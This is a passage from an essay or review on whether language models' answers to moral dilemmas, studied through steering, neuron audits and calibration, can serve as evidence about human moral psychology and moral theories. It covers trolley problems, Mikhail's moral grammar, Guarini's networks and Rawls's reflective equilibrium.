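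The directions only partly match the human categories. The theory groups care with fairness, and loyalty with authority and sanctity. Loyalty and authority were close together in all 14 models, as the theory predicts. But fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models, and sanctity was separate from the other four foundations in 12. Yu and colleagues point out that the grouping also varies between human cultures, so the mismatch doesn't show that the models differ from everyone. Still, it counts against the paper's claim that the models encode moral concepts in a way "isomorphic to human judgment", meaning with the same structure.

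In the intervention, the models rated statements from 1 to 5 on a moral questionnaire while the researchers pushed the models' activity along a foundation's direction, by up to 20% of the activity's usual size. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for that foundation rose with a positive push and fell with a negative one, roughly in a straight line. The effects were small. Based on the reported slopes, the strongest push raised the score by about 0.3 points in the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B and by less than 0.1 in the earlier version.

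The 68 out of 70 is also less impressive because the researchers tried every layer and kept the one where the score rose most steeply, provided the response was close to a straight line. A small push in almost any direction should have a nearly straight-line effect, and by luck it would raise the score at about half the layers. If a model's layers amounted to only five independent tries, a random direction would raise the score at least once 97% of the time, or in about 68 of 70 combinations. Five is only an illustration, and random directions might have much weaker effects. Steering with random directions of the same size would show whether chance explains the result, but Yu and colleagues do not report doing so.

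A second experiment is better evidence, because the researchers chose the layer using the moral questionnaire and then measured the effect on a different questionnaire about general values. Pushing from authority towards care should, for example, raise a model's score for benevolence and lower its score for tradition. The change was in the expected direction in 64 of 84 cases, where chance would give 42, although some of the measures overlap. Answers to a question about political views changed as expected in only 4 of 14 models. Results also varied widely between models, with all seven measures changing as expected in four models and none in the early version of Mistral 7B.

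The researchers also tried to split the directions into smaller parts using a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites each list of numbers as a few dozen active features out of a much larger set. In 17 of 20 cases, pushing along the ten features closest to a foundation's direction changed the questionnaire score more than pushing along the direction itself. Some features seem to have a clear moral meaning, such as one that responds to descriptions of extreme suffering. Another, which GPT-5.1 and human reviewers assigned to authority, responds to phrases like "assistant professor".

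These results all concern questionnaires. The researchers did not test whether steering changes a model's verdict on a case like the footbridge dilemma, which is what the process claim is about.

### An audit of one model's neurons

In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) recorded which neurons stand out when a model answers a moral question. A neuron is a unit in the network that outputs one number. They used Transluce, a platform that automatically writes a description of each neuron and scores the neuron's activity against its own extremes. They labelled a neuron "ethics" if its description contained a word such as "moral", "harm" or "fairness", except for 88 neurons that they excluded by hand.

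The 54 prompts included 31 trolley problems, all with five lives against one. Fifteen of these varied how the trolley could be diverted, and 16 varied who the people were. About 5% of the neurons had an ethics label, whatever the type of prompt. In the trolley problems, the highest-scoring ethics neuron typically ranked third, compared with ninth for the other prompts.

Many of the other high-ranking neurons reflected the setting of the story. A neuron described as "Override" ranked high when the trolley had to be diverted by software. All 16 prompts that varied the people had a lever, and a neuron for pulling levers was among the top five non-ethics neurons in 7 of them. It was in the top five for only 1 of the 15 prompts that varied the mechanism. When the task was to rank the moral foundations, the top ethics neuron was in 78th place, even though the prompt was full of moral words.

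Dasdan and colleagues suggest that the wording of a prompt may select a family of features, such as medical or legal ones, and that the model then answers within that frame. They present this as a hypothesis because they observed the network without changing anything inside it. The neurons may respond to words in the prompt without affecting the verdict. The neurons may also be part of good reasoning, since a sound judgment about a medical dilemma needs medical knowledge. For the same reason, the researchers warn against concluding from the 5% that ethics plays a small role. The study also had no non-moral prompts for comparison, so a request for a cake recipe might produce 5% as well.

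The recordings also can't explain particular verdicts. The model recommended intervening in 19 of the 31 trolley problems, made no clear choice in 11, and recommended doing nothing in one, where five wealthy people were on the main track and a homeless person was on the other. But the researchers recorded the neurons and the verdicts in separate runs, one of each per prompt. The neuron scores also combine the prompt with the model's answer, so an ethics neuron may be reacting to moral words that the model wrote.

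In a small temperature check from an earlier set of recordings, they ran 17 of the prompts once at each of six temperatures from 0 to 0.5. The share of ethics neurons stayed between 5.7% and 6.0%, and the median rank of the first ethics neuron varied between 8 and 12. They say that without repeated runs this cannot establish that temperature makes no difference. Some stability was also guaranteed, because temperature affects only which tokens the model writes, not its activity while reading the prompt. The check also did not test whether the verdicts were stable.

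### Which results survive other settings

Researchers who look inside a model still have to choose settings. The table shows what happened when these two teams changed some of theirs.

| Setting | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Layer (Yu and colleagues) | All layers instead of the best one | In the early version of Llama 3.1 8B, directions pointed the wrong way in 33% of layers |
| Measure of separation (Yu and colleagues) | Two alternatives | Almost the same ranking of models and foundations |
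| Strength of the push (Yu and colleagues) | 40% instead of 20% | Two models lost about 5 points on a general knowledge test |
| Score threshold (Dasdan and colleagues) | Minimum of 1 instead of 0 | Share of ethics neurons rose from about 5% to 6%, with ranks unchanged |
| Classifier (Dasdan and colleagues) | One neuron loses its ethics label | First ethics neuron in trolley problems fell from third to sixth or seventh |
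| Prompt (Dasdan and colleagues) | Same words, different spacing, separate run | First ethics neuron moved from fourth to second |

The finding that models contain some readable information about moral categories is fairly robust. It holds in seven models and on several measures, and the scenarios used to test it were similar in length and did not share a negative tone. The finding that ethics neurons rank higher in trolley problems is fragile because much of it depends on one neuron. This neuron, whose description mentions ethical dilemmas, utilitarianism and saving people, ranked in the top ten in every trolley problem. It may respond to a familiar type of philosophical puzzle, though Dasdan and colleagues caution that its ranking does not establish its function.

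### What a shared process would require

Even if every result held up, showing that models and people share a process would require a specified human process for comparison. Moral Foundations Theory describes what people care about, not the steps they take from a story to a verdict. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished between what a system computes, the steps it uses, and the physical parts that carry out those steps. Comparing verdicts concerns the first level, and comparing a network's activity with brain scans mostly concerns the third. The claim of a shared process concerns the second, so testing it requires describing the steps that both models and people follow.

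A simple proposal might be that people estimate how many lives an act would save, check whether it uses someone as a means, and approve if the lives saved outweigh a penalty for using someone. Researchers would need to map each step to something in the model, such as one direction for the number of lives and another for using someone as a means. They should choose this mapping before testing it, because with dozens of layers and thousands of features to choose from, they could otherwise find something that fits almost any proposal.

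The last requirement is that interventions on corresponding steps have matching effects. In a technique called activation patching, researchers copy part of the activity from one run of a model into another. They could copy the activity that represents "nobody is used as a means" from the trolley case into the footbridge case. If the proposal is right, the model should then rate pushing the person about as acceptable as diverting the trolley, and the number of lives should affect its answer as much as before. If the model instead recognises the footbridge case and repeats the usual answer, the patch should change little.

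Psychologists cannot patch a person's brain in this way, but they can interfere with a step in the person's reasoning from outside. For example, doing mental arithmetic while reading a dilemma might make it harder to keep track of the number of lives. If so, participants' verdicts should depend less on that number, and weakening the corresponding direction in the model should have the same effect on the same cases. Random directions and non-moral questions would serve as controls in the model. Neither of the 2026 studies attempts this comparison, and Dasdan and colleagues say they are not claiming a structural analogy between human moral cognition and the model's activity.

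### Is a more abstract likeness enough?

Comparing the steps that models and people follow doesn't require neurons and layers to correspond. Two people's brains differ in countless ways, but both people can add up a restaurant bill by the same method. A more abstract claim, that models and people both take harm into account, would also be true of a program that counts violent words and condemns any story with more than three. Such a program would agree with people about many assaults, but it would also condemn a surgeon if a story described a successful operation in detail. The most abstract claim, that models and people turn similar stories into similar verdicts, is only a claim about outputs. A claim about process can therefore be abstract, but it must be specific enough to rule out programs like this one.

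For some purposes, a model doesn't need to resemble people. Dasdan and colleagues propose a standard called *mechanistic alignment*, which requires that the features carrying ethically relevant information cause the model's moral conclusions, even when the wording changes. This is close to moral competence as Haas and colleagues define it. A model could meet the standard through steps that no person uses. Such a model might satisfy someone who wants sound advice, but not a psychologist who hopes to experiment on it to learn how people judge.

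## What model answers show about human moral psychology

A model's answers can be informative about human moral judgment even if the model reaches them differently than people do. Some theories of human moral judgment rest on claims about what is possible, such as that nobody could learn certain moral distinctions from experience alone. A system that learned them that way would count against that claim, whatever steps it followed. Other theories concern the steps people follow to reach a judgment, and a model's answers are much harder to use as evidence about those.

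### A moral grammar

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that speakers follow grammatical rules they cannot state, and that children could not learn these rules without some innate knowledge of language. In *Universal moral grammar*, Mikhail (2007) applies both ideas to morality. He thinks people judge cases as intuitive lawyers, by working out who did what to whom and with what intention, and then applying rules they are not aware of.

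Mikhail explains trolley problems with two legal rules. The prohibition of intentional battery forbids causing harmful contact with someone who has not consented. The principle of double effect allows an exception when the harm is only a side effect of achieving a greater good and there is no better alternative. Diverting the trolley falls under the exception, because the plan would work just as well if the side track were empty. Pushing a person off the footbridge does not, because the plan depends on that person's body to stop the trolley.

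The figures of 89% and 11% for these two dilemmas come from Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007). In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, they asked whether people consciously reason from principles they understand, and found a mismatch between people's judgments and their justifications. In *The Psychological Origins of the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Cushman (2014) considers it well established that double effect describes a consistent feature of human judgment. Psychologists disagree about the cause, and most of their theories treat the feature as an accidental by-product of how the mind is built.

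Mikhail argues that part of this knowledge is innate because children know more moral structure than their experience could have taught them. This is known as the argument from the *poverty of the moral stimulus*. Chandra Sripada objected that children only need to learn simple commands such as "share your toys". In *The Poverty of the Moral Stimulus*, Mikhail (2008) replies that even young children's moral knowledge is far more complex and resembles a legal code, with abstract theories of crime, contract and agency. He argues that neither explicit instruction nor any known process of imitation or socialisation can explain this knowledge, so it may be innate.

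Rex (2016), in *Gramática Moral Universal*, finds the argument unconvincing because children get much more help with morality than with grammar. Adults rarely produce ungrammatical sentences to label them as wrong, but children hit each other and break things every day, and adults tell them not to. Rex cites an estimate by the psychologist Martin Hoffman that children aged 2 to 10 receive about 50 admonitions a day from their parents, or more than 15,000 a year. Defenders of moral grammar reply that a command like "always keep your promises" doesn't tell a child when breaking a promise is acceptable. Rex answers that parents also give reasons and point out the victim's suffering, and that children learn from stories and from quarrels over how to share things.

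He concedes that a long list of moral lessons does not refute Mikhail. The critic has to show that the lessons are enough to explain what children end up knowing. Nobody can control all the moral lessons a child receives to test this, but researchers can choose the text they train a network on.

### Learnable from text, learnable by a child

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o both approve of diverting the trolley far more often than of pushing the person, as double effect predicts. But the footbridge case also differs from the trolley case in requiring physical force against the victim. Four cases would separate the two explanations:

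| | The death is a side effect | The death is the means |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pulls a lever | The trolley turns onto a side track and kills someone there | A trapdoor drops someone in front of the trolley, which stops |
| The agent uses physical force | The agent runs across a narrow bridge to reach the switch and knocks someone off | The agent pushes someone off a bridge in front of the trolley, which stops |

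A respondent who follows the doctrine of double effect should object more to the cases in the right-hand column, while one who dislikes physical force should object more to those in the bottom row. The standard pair compares the top-left case with the bottom-right case, so both respondents would give the usual answers.

A model that follows the columns, even in new stories without trolleys, could have learned the distinction from ordinary talk about harm and intention. It could also have learned it from philosophers' many published explanations of double effect, or from people who rated its answers during its training as an assistant. A five-year-old has learned from neither the philosophers nor the raters. To exclude these two sources, researchers would have to remove discussions of the principle from a model's training text and test the model before its assistant training.

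Even then, the result would show only that the distinction can be learned from some data, whereas Mikhail's argument concerns the data a child gets. Millière and Buckner make the same contrast in their review of the dispute about grammar. For decades, many linguists held that nobody could learn the rules of a language from data alone. Language models now give reason to doubt that claim. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment in which models saw only text with subjects and verbs next to each other, yet still made verbs agree with subjects many words away.

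Chomsky's poverty-of-the-stimulus argument holds that what children hear is compatible with many possible grammars, and that the right one is not obviously the simplest. Children find it anyway, without explicit correction and without making the mistakes the other grammars would lead one to expect. Millière and Buckner conclude that large models do not directly challenge this argument, because they learn from text and code rather than speech, and from far more words than any child hears. *Large Language Models and the Rationalist Empiricist Debate* (2024) says that models learn language because their stimulus is rich, whereas people learn it despite a poor one. The paper responds to Steven Piantadosi, who argued in 2023 that language models refute central claims of Chomsky's school.

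The gap is at least as wide for morality. A child who heard 15,000 admonitions a year would hear 120,000 between the ages of 2 and 10, or 2.4 million words if each contained 20. A model's training text often contains trillions of words, and even one trillion would be about 400,000 times as much. Children hear many other things that bear on morality, but not enough to close the gap.

In other ways, children have more to learn from than models do. A child who pushes another child off a swing sees him cry and gets punished, while a model at most reads about such events. If a small model trained on only as much language as a child encounters failed to learn the distinction between means and side effects, that would not prove the distinction is innate, because the model might have failed for lack of the child's other experience.

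Success would be more informative. Millière and Buckner say that researchers can use small models trained in more child-like conditions to test hypotheses about how children acquire language, such as whether they could learn a construction from indirect evidence alone. For morality, researchers could train one small model on the kind of speech and stories young children hear, and a second on the same material without any passage in which someone excuses a harm as unintended. If both models' answers to new cases followed the columns of the table, learning the distinction would require neither innate moral rules nor direct lessons about intention.

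A defender of moral grammar could still argue that the pattern in the text comes from an innate moral grammar in adults. Their speech and stories would reflect that grammar, and the model may learn it from them. This would not support the claim that each child needs innate rules, since children hear adults speak and could learn the pattern the same way. But the experiment could not show why people began to judge this way.

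### Guarini's small networks

Philosophers brought neural networks into a related dispute long before large language models existed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), generalists think morality is best understood through principles, and particularists deny this. The best-known particularist, Jonathan Dancy, thinks moral questions have right answers but that we don't need principles to find them. When critics asked how anyone could learn right from wrong without principles, Dancy suggested that neural networks might show how.

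Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, describes the philosopher Marcello Guarini's first experiment, in which he trained a network on 22 simple cases and tested it on 38 others. "Jack kills Jill; innocent lives are saved" counted as permissible, but "Jack kills Jill; Jack makes lots of money" did not. The network classified the new cases fairly well, but it was sensitive to the choice of training cases. It could become biased against men or women if Jack and Jill did not appear equally often in the same roles.

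Guarini (2006) concluded in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases* that a network might be able to classify non-trivial cases without using moral principles, but that reclassifying them is more of a problem. People sometimes notice that they have judged two similar cases differently, look for a relevant difference, and change one of the verdicts if they find none. Guarini argued that principles seem to matter for this kind of revision. His network could not state a principle or give a reason for its verdicts.

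Guarini trained a later version on 59 cases and tested it on 267 more. The network processed each case one phrase at a time and then output a single number. The training targets were 1 for permissible and −1 for impermissible. It has over 200 adjustable weights even without its feedback connections, so by Roberts and Pashler's reasoning it's no surprise that it could fit 59 cases. The 267 new cases are a better test, although they recombined the same few agents, acts, motives and consequences.

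Guarini also examined the network's internal activity. Each case produced a pattern of activity in 24 units, which he treated as a point in 24-dimensional space, so that similar cases lay close together. *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (Guarini, 2013) discusses a case in which Jill kills Jack to free herself from a burden that someone imposed on her. The network classified this as impermissible, as he had trained it to, but by a statistical measure of distance the case was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones. Freedom from the burden seemed to count in favour of the act, but the killing seemed to outweigh that.

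Guarini concludes that *contributory standards* describe the network better than Dancy's particularism does. A contributory standard is a consideration that always counts in the same direction but that others can outweigh, such as "killing counts against an act". This is a reasonable description of the network, but it is weak evidence about people because Guarini chose the correct answers for the training cases himself. If his own judgments followed contributory standards, a network trained to imitate them would probably show the same regularities. The experiment does show that a system can come to behave as if it weighed such considerations without anyone programming them in.

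### Is a reasoning model a deliberating person?

Greene's dual-process theory describes the steps by which people reach moral judgments. It contrasts emotional responses inherited from our primate ancestors with a capacity for abstract reasoning, and it predicts that people who deliberate more will give more utilitarian answers. Defenders of moral grammar object that people must work out who pushed whom, and whether it was on purpose, before they can react emotionally to the push. *Our multi-system moral psychology* (Cushman, Young and Greene, 2010) describes this objection as implying that the judgment causes the emotion, rather than the reverse.

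Models that reason before answering seem like a convenient way to study deliberation. Their claimed "utilitarian turn" seemed to fit Greene's prediction, but Himmelreich only partly replicated it. The experiment by Samway and colleagues offers a cleaner comparison because the same models wrote their reasons before answering in one condition and after answering in the other. The models chose to save the larger group more often when they wrote their reasons first.

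But these models probably did not do what a deliberating person does. In Greene's theory, deliberation has to overcome an emotional alarm, and there is little reason to think a model has such an alarm when it answers at once. Its quick answer comes from the same weights as its slow one, and those weights reflect much text by people who had already deliberated. A model may therefore give the conclusion of a philosophy essay as its first answer.

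Developers also commonly train reasoning models on mathematics and programming problems with answers that a computer can check, which might encourage a model to treat a dilemma as a calculation. A person who thinks about a dilemma for another minute gets no such training. Comparing a single model's answers with thinking mode on and off reduces this problem, but the training has still shaped the weights that both modes use.

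A fairer comparison would vary the amount of deliberation in both people and models. Psychologists can hurry people or give them a second task, and researchers can limit how many tokens a model writes before its verdict. If approval of pushing rose steadily as the token limit increased, under several wordings, the model would at least behave as the theory predicts for people. The thinking-mode study cannot show such a trend because it compared only two modes.

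The philosopher Guy Kahane and his colleagues object that sacrificial dilemmas measure only the willingness to harm one person to save more, while utilitarianism also demands impartial concern for everyone. This objection applies to the human experiments as well. One person may approve of pushing because he cares about the five as much as about his own family, and another because hurting someone doesn't bother him much. Kahane and his colleagues found that people who approved of such sacrifices did not generally show more impartial concern on other questions, such as how much to give to distant strangers.

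If Kahane and his colleagues are right, the finding that o3-mini mostly approved of pushing when the prompt described the case is little evidence about whether reasoning makes a model utilitarian. A researcher would also have to ask the model whether a well-paid person must give most of her income to strangers, or whether a father may save his own child when he could save two others. Assistant training may even make the two kinds of answer diverge, since developers discourage models from endorsing violence but not from expressing concern for others. If longer thinking raised approval of pushing but left the answers about money and family unchanged, it would have made the model more willing to accept harm but not more utilitarian in Kahane's sense.

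### Uses that survive

Model answers are weakest as a direct test between theories of how people judge. Double effect and a simple aversion to physical force make different predictions about the trapdoor case, but a model's answer to that case may depend on the prompt. o3's approval of pushing varied widely across Himmelreich's four prompts, so supporters of either theory might find a prompt that produces the answer their theory predicts. Even a stable answer would be evidence about people only if the model and people shared the relevant steps in reaching their judgments.

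Looking inside a model does not avoid this difficulty. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) tested whether models divide six moral foundations into the two groups described by Moral Foundations Theory, one concerned with individuals and the other with holding communities together. Six foundations can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the predicted division would fit best by chance one time in ten. The test therefore could not have reached the usual 5% threshold, as the paper acknowledges. The paper found no sign of the predicted division and attributes the structure it did find to the statistics of the training text. Those statistics reflect what people write, and people may organise their moral concerns differently from how words occur together.

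A theory of *learning* is easier to test because it predicts what a learner could acquire from given data. Comparing two small models trained on different text would test such a prediction directly. Dependence on the settings is still a problem, but researchers can run both models under the same range of settings and see whether the difference persists.

Models are also useful for generating hypotheses. Dependence on the settings does little harm here, because researchers then test the hypotheses on people. A result that appears under only one odd prompt may waste an experiment, so it makes sense to start with results that hold under several. The finding by Samway and colleagues suggests one hypothesis. If models favour the larger group when they write reasons first, without an emotion to overcome, writing reasons may make numbers more prominent for people too. Researchers could ask some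 participants to write down their reasons before answering and others to wait silently for the same time. If only the time to overcome an emotion matters, the two groups should answer alike. Guarini's network suggests another hypothesis, that people who condemn an act may be easiest to persuade by analogy when their other judgments place it close to acts they accept.

Dependence on the settings weakens a proof of possibility less than it weakens other kinds of evidence. Suppose someone claims that no system can learn to distinguish means from side effects without innate moral rules. A single system that learns the distinction without such rules refutes the claim, even if the system fails to draw it under other settings.

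A model that guesses is very unlikely to get ten pairs of cases right, but if a researcher tries 100 settings and the guesses are independent, the chance that at least one setting succeeds is about 9%. The researcher therefore needs to test the winning setting on cases that weren't used to choose it, to check that its success wasn't luck. The setting also must not supply the ability being tested, as a prompt that explained double effect would.

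The models that Yu and colleagues studied already support a modest proof of this kind, since they picked up some information about moral categories just from predicting text. To bear on Mikhail's argument, a model would have to learn the harder distinction between means and side effects from the kind of data children get. This would not show that children learn the distinction in the same way. But Mikhail infers that moral knowledge may be innate because he sees no other explanation for it, so a working alternative would weaken his inference even if children learn some other way.

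## Whether model answers are evidence for moral theories

Utilitarianism is a theory of what is right, not of how people judge. A utilitarian can accept that most people disapprove of pushing someone off a footbridge to save five others and still hold that pushing is right. Yet philosophers often count this disapproval as evidence against utilitarianism. Whether a model's disapproval could also count as evidence depends on why people's disapproval counts.

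### How verdicts enter moral argument

The usual answer comes from the political philosopher John Rawls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes his method as the dominant one in moral and political philosophy. Someone using it looks for principles that explain her moral judgments, and when a principle conflicts with a judgment, she revises one of them. For example, the principle that one should always save the greater number fits her verdict that diverting the trolley is permissible, but conflicts with her verdict that pushing someone off the footbridge is wrong. She can drop the principle, add an exception for using a person as a means, or decide that pushing is right after all. She reaches *reflective equilibrium* when her principles and judgments agree. In the *wide* version that Rawls favoured, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for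 them, and relevant theories from fields such as psychology. The footbridge verdict therefore counts against utilitarianism without refuting it, because a utilitarian with good enough arguments can keep the theory and give up the verdict.

Rawls started only from a person's *considered judgments*, which she makes when she has the ability, opportunity and desire to judge well. She should be reasonably well informed, not scared or upset, and have nothing to gain or lose from the answer. Rawls also discarded judgments made with hesitation. *Reflective Equilibrium*, an entry on Encyclopedia.com, also excludes judgments that are not stable over time.

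A person seeking reflective equilibrium must also work from her own judgments. Even an elegant theory changes her equilibrium only if it persuades her. She can't use a verdict from GPT-4o directly and needs a reason to give it weight, as she would with a stranger's verdict. Some philosophers do include other people's judgments, which they collect through surveys or interviews. Baderin proposes using the public's verdicts on particular cases but not its theories. The advantage is that the public's verdicts do not depend on moral principles, while a philosopher's verdicts are almost always influenced by the principles she defends. Models' verdicts lack this advantage because their training text includes philosophers' principles along with everyone's verdicts.

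Norman Daniels, who developed Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium further, held that a background theory supports a moral principle only if the theory rests on something other than the judgments that already support the principle. Someone who thinks it is wrong to push a man off a footbridge to save five others cannot strengthen her case with a theory of human dignity if her only reason for accepting the theory is that it implies that pushing him is wrong.

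### Doubts about human intuitions

Critics have long objected that judgments can fit together perfectly and still be wrong, just as the events in a novel can fit together without having happened. Defenders reply that someone who has considered all the relevant arguments is at least more credible than someone who has not. But the judgments that person starts from still matter, and experimental philosophers have questioned them.

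Experimental philosophers use surveys and experiments to test claims that other philosophers make without them. *Experimental Philosophy* (Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen 2026) describes an example about free will. In a deterministic universe, the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. In an early survey, most people said that a particular person in such a universe, for example someone who steals a necklace, acted of his own free will. In a later study, people tended to hold someone in such a universe morally responsible when the description was concrete but not when it was abstract.

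Such findings are the basis of the *restrictionist challenge*. Some verdicts differ between groups, and some change with how a researcher presents the case. The challenge holds that philosophers should not build theories on untested verdicts, because nobody can reliably tell without testing which verdicts vary in these ways. Knobe, in *Conflicting Intuitions*, argues that much of the disagreement is within individuals, who feel pulled both ways by the same case. Philosophers dispute how far the challenge reaches. Some doubt that the effects on moral verdicts are large enough to matter, and others deny that philosophers rely on intuitions at all.

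The most common defence is that philosophers are experts, so their verdicts deserve more trust than those of survey participants. However, experiments have found that irrelevant factors sway philosophers too. Sytsma and colleagues also note that expertise usually requires feedback. Chess players can learn from a lost game that they misjudged a position, but philosophers get no comparable feedback on their verdicts about the footbridge case.

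Peter Singer, a utilitarian, gives a reason to distrust that verdict in particular. He argues that people recoil from pushing because our ancestors evolved to react emotionally to violence at close range, whereas nobody could kill by diverting a trolley until the past century or two. He thinks this difference has no moral significance. An advocate of reflective equilibrium can accept his argument and revise the verdict, since wide equilibrium includes theories about where judgments come from.

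A model has no ancestors who fought at close range, but it learned from text written by people whose ancestors did, so it may have acquired the verdict without the emotion.

### Artificial intuitions

*Philosophical Significance of Artificial Intuitions* defends the idea that if human intuitions are unreliable, a model's might be better. It contrasts two uses of models in experimental philosophy. In one, *predictive* research, the model stands in for people, so its answers should resemble theirs. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025) used GPT-3.5 this way in *Can Machines Philosophize?*. They told it to impersonate each of 535 physicists and philosophers of science who had rated 30 statements about whether science describes the world as it really is. The model's average ratings differed from the human ones by only a few percent.

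In *non-predictive* research, researchers don't expect the model's answers to match people's, so a mismatch is not a failure. They in effect treat the model's answers as better than people's for philosophical purposes. *Philosophical Significance of Artificial Intuitions* argues for trying this because irrelevant factors and conceptual misunderstandings distort people's answers, and models may soon be able to avoid both.

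The paper tests this with questions about free will and determinism. Models understood the scenarios better than human participants did, especially the deterministic ones, but framing and question order still strongly affected their answers. The paper concludes that models need substantial technical improvements before they can be a reliable source of philosophical intuitions.

The result on comprehension is the best evidence for the proposal. Some people take determinism to mean that their decisions make no difference to what they do. They are answering a different question from the one the philosopher asked, so by Rawls's standard they lack the ability to judge the case. A model that understands the case meets this requirement. But understanding the case is not enough to get the verdict right. Philosophers who think free will is compatible with determinism and those who think it isn't all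 understand determinism, and they still disagree.

Saim and Jiang found that adding an emotion to a situation reversed fewer verdicts in more capable models, which gives some support to the hope that models will overcome irrelevant influences. But removing known sources of error does not by itself make a model's verdicts accurate, just as a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is unreliable even though draughts do not affect it.

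Rawls's conditions give a more complete checklist, although they need some translation to apply to a model:

| Condition | What it excludes in people | Something comparable in a model |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Being badly informed | Misreading the case, as GPT-4 did with the "rightfully convicted" prisoners |
| Opportunity | Being scared or upset | Reacting to an added word such as "remorse" |
| Desire | Standing to gain or lose | Having learned to give answers that its developers or raters prefer |
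| Confidence | Hesitating | Splitting its verdicts evenly over repeated runs |
| Stability | Changing one's mind from day to day | GPT-4o's yes rate falling from 30% to 14% in nine days |

A researcher could keep only verdicts that stay the same across wordings, answer orders, irrelevant additions and dates. GPT-4o's verdict on the trolley would fail, since its approval ranged from 14% to 100% across Himmelreich's four prompts. Its refusal to endorse pushing would do better, because it never approved of pushing on any of them. But that consistency may come from assistant training that discourages models from endorsing violence, a reason unrelated to whether the verdict is right. In that case, the verdict fails the condition about desire.

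### A dilemma about calibration

Using a model's verdicts as moral evidence causes problems whether or not the model is calibrated to agree with people.

A researcher could calibrate the invented model from the temperature example by changing only its temperature, so that it approved of pushing in 17% of runs, to match Many Labs 2, or in 30% if 30% of people had approved. The calibrated percentage therefore adds no information about pushing beyond what the survey provides. Counting both as evidence would use the same judgments twice, which Daniels's rule forbids.

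Calibration also copies people's mistakes. If you adjust a new thermometer until it agrees with an old one, the new one cannot reveal that the old one reads two degrees too high. Similarly, a model calibrated to public opinion in a slave-owning society would rate slavery as acceptable. Dale and Saad write in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that, given humanity's moral track record, aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one.

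A calibrated model's answers can still be useful as indirect evidence of what people think where nobody has run a survey. They have at most as much moral weight as people's own judgments.

An uncalibrated model can disagree with people, so its answers could in principle correct theirs. When the prompt described the footbridge case, o3-mini approved of pushing in 71% of runs. Those answers may give proper weight to something most people neglect, or they may be wrong. To decide, we would need a reason to trust the model other than its agreement with people.

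In other fields, such reasons come from results, as when people trust a weather model because its forecasts come true. Moral verdicts have no comparable check, and critics of philosophers' expertise make the same complaint about philosophers. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* is more hopeful about future systems. One of its reasons is that people presumably know many things about philosophy, and an AI could plausibly mimic whatever lets them know these things. This is a fair point against anyone who thinks that people have moral knowledge and that machines never could. But an AI that mimics people may also copy their errors, and the argument gives no way to tell which of its verdicts are wrong. Another of Forethought's reasons is that an AI could do philosophy quickly because philosophy needs no contact with the physical world, but this also means that no experiment would reveal the AI's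 mistakes.

Existing models fall between the two choices. Training on human text and ratings has already made their verdicts more like people's, even if nobody adjusts the settings to match a survey. A model's agreement with people therefore adds little to the human evidence, and where it disagrees, its verdict needs independent support.

### New cases, inconsistencies and arguments

A defender of artificial intuitions can reply that a model that agrees with people on familiar cases is still useful for new kinds of cases, such as whether a company may sell songs in an imitation of a dead singer's voice. In the same way, a new thermometer that agrees with the old one is useful in places the old one cannot reach. Joe Carlsmith argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that AI systems will face philosophical questions that people cannot answer for them. He wants them to extend concepts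 like honesty and harm to unfamiliar situations in ways that people would endorse on reflection.

Agreement on familiar cases does not determine how to judge new ones. A utilitarian and a deontologist both condemn killing strangers at random, but they disagree about the footbridge case. Similarly, nobody could have predicted the sixth output of Flanagan's computer from the first five. A physicist can trust a thermometer between two tested temperatures because she knows how its liquid expands. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how a model gets from familiar cases to new ones. The rewordings by Schröder and colleagues showed that an older model could go badly wrong on sentences that still looked familiar.

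Researchers could test this reply by asking a model to predict what people will think of a new case after discussing it for a week, then having people discuss it. If the model's predictions were usually right, its verdicts on other new cases would be good evidence of what people would conclude on reflection. Those verdicts would extend the human evidence to new questions, but they would still be human evidence, with whatever faults it has.

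Models might also help by exposing inconsistencies. Suppose a philosopher believes that it is wrong to kill one patient to save five, that it is permissible to divert the trolley, and that only the number of deaths matters. If a model's answer reveals the conflict, she has a reason to revise at least one of these views. Because she can see the conflict for herself, this is true even if the model's own moral verdicts are worthless, and even if its answer would not have revealed the conflict at another temperature setting.

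An inconsistency shows that at least one of her beliefs is false but not which one. She could give up either verdict or the claim about numbers, and asking the model to choose would again raise the question of whether to trust it. If Knobe is right that individuals often have conflicting intuitions about one case, the model will also find many conflicts that careful thought does not remove. A more coherent set of opinions is not necessarily better. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera found that GPT-3.5's impersonations were more coherent than the people they imitated. The prompts for the philosophers named each one's position, so some of that coherence may have come from the model following the label more strictly than a person would.

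The most successful reply is that a model can supply arguments, which readers can assess on their merits. If a model writes a valid argument from premises a reader accepts, she has a reason to accept the conclusion, however the argument was produced. Mathematicians can likewise check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. Neither calibration nor parameter dependence is a problem for this reply, because a good argument is still good if it appears in only one run out of a hundred.

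This reply works because it no longer uses the model's verdict as evidence. If the argument assumes that pushing is obviously wrong, the reader has to judge that for herself. She also needs to know how the argument was produced. Ye and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Simmons in which models wrote moral justifications to suit whatever political identity the prompt suggested. A model that can argue well for either side will produce a good case for utilitarianism if asked for one. The reader should therefore also ask for the best case against it, and remember that fluent writing can make weak reasons look stronger.

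*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025) uses Rawls's method to guide how developers align models with human values. This use does not require the models' answers to be moral evidence.

### Testing 39 models for consistency

One model's answer may be weak evidence for a moral theory, but agreement among many models might seem stronger, as when several witnesses tell the same story. In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror (2025) looked for a shared set of moral preferences in 39 models, using a method economists developed to study shoppers.

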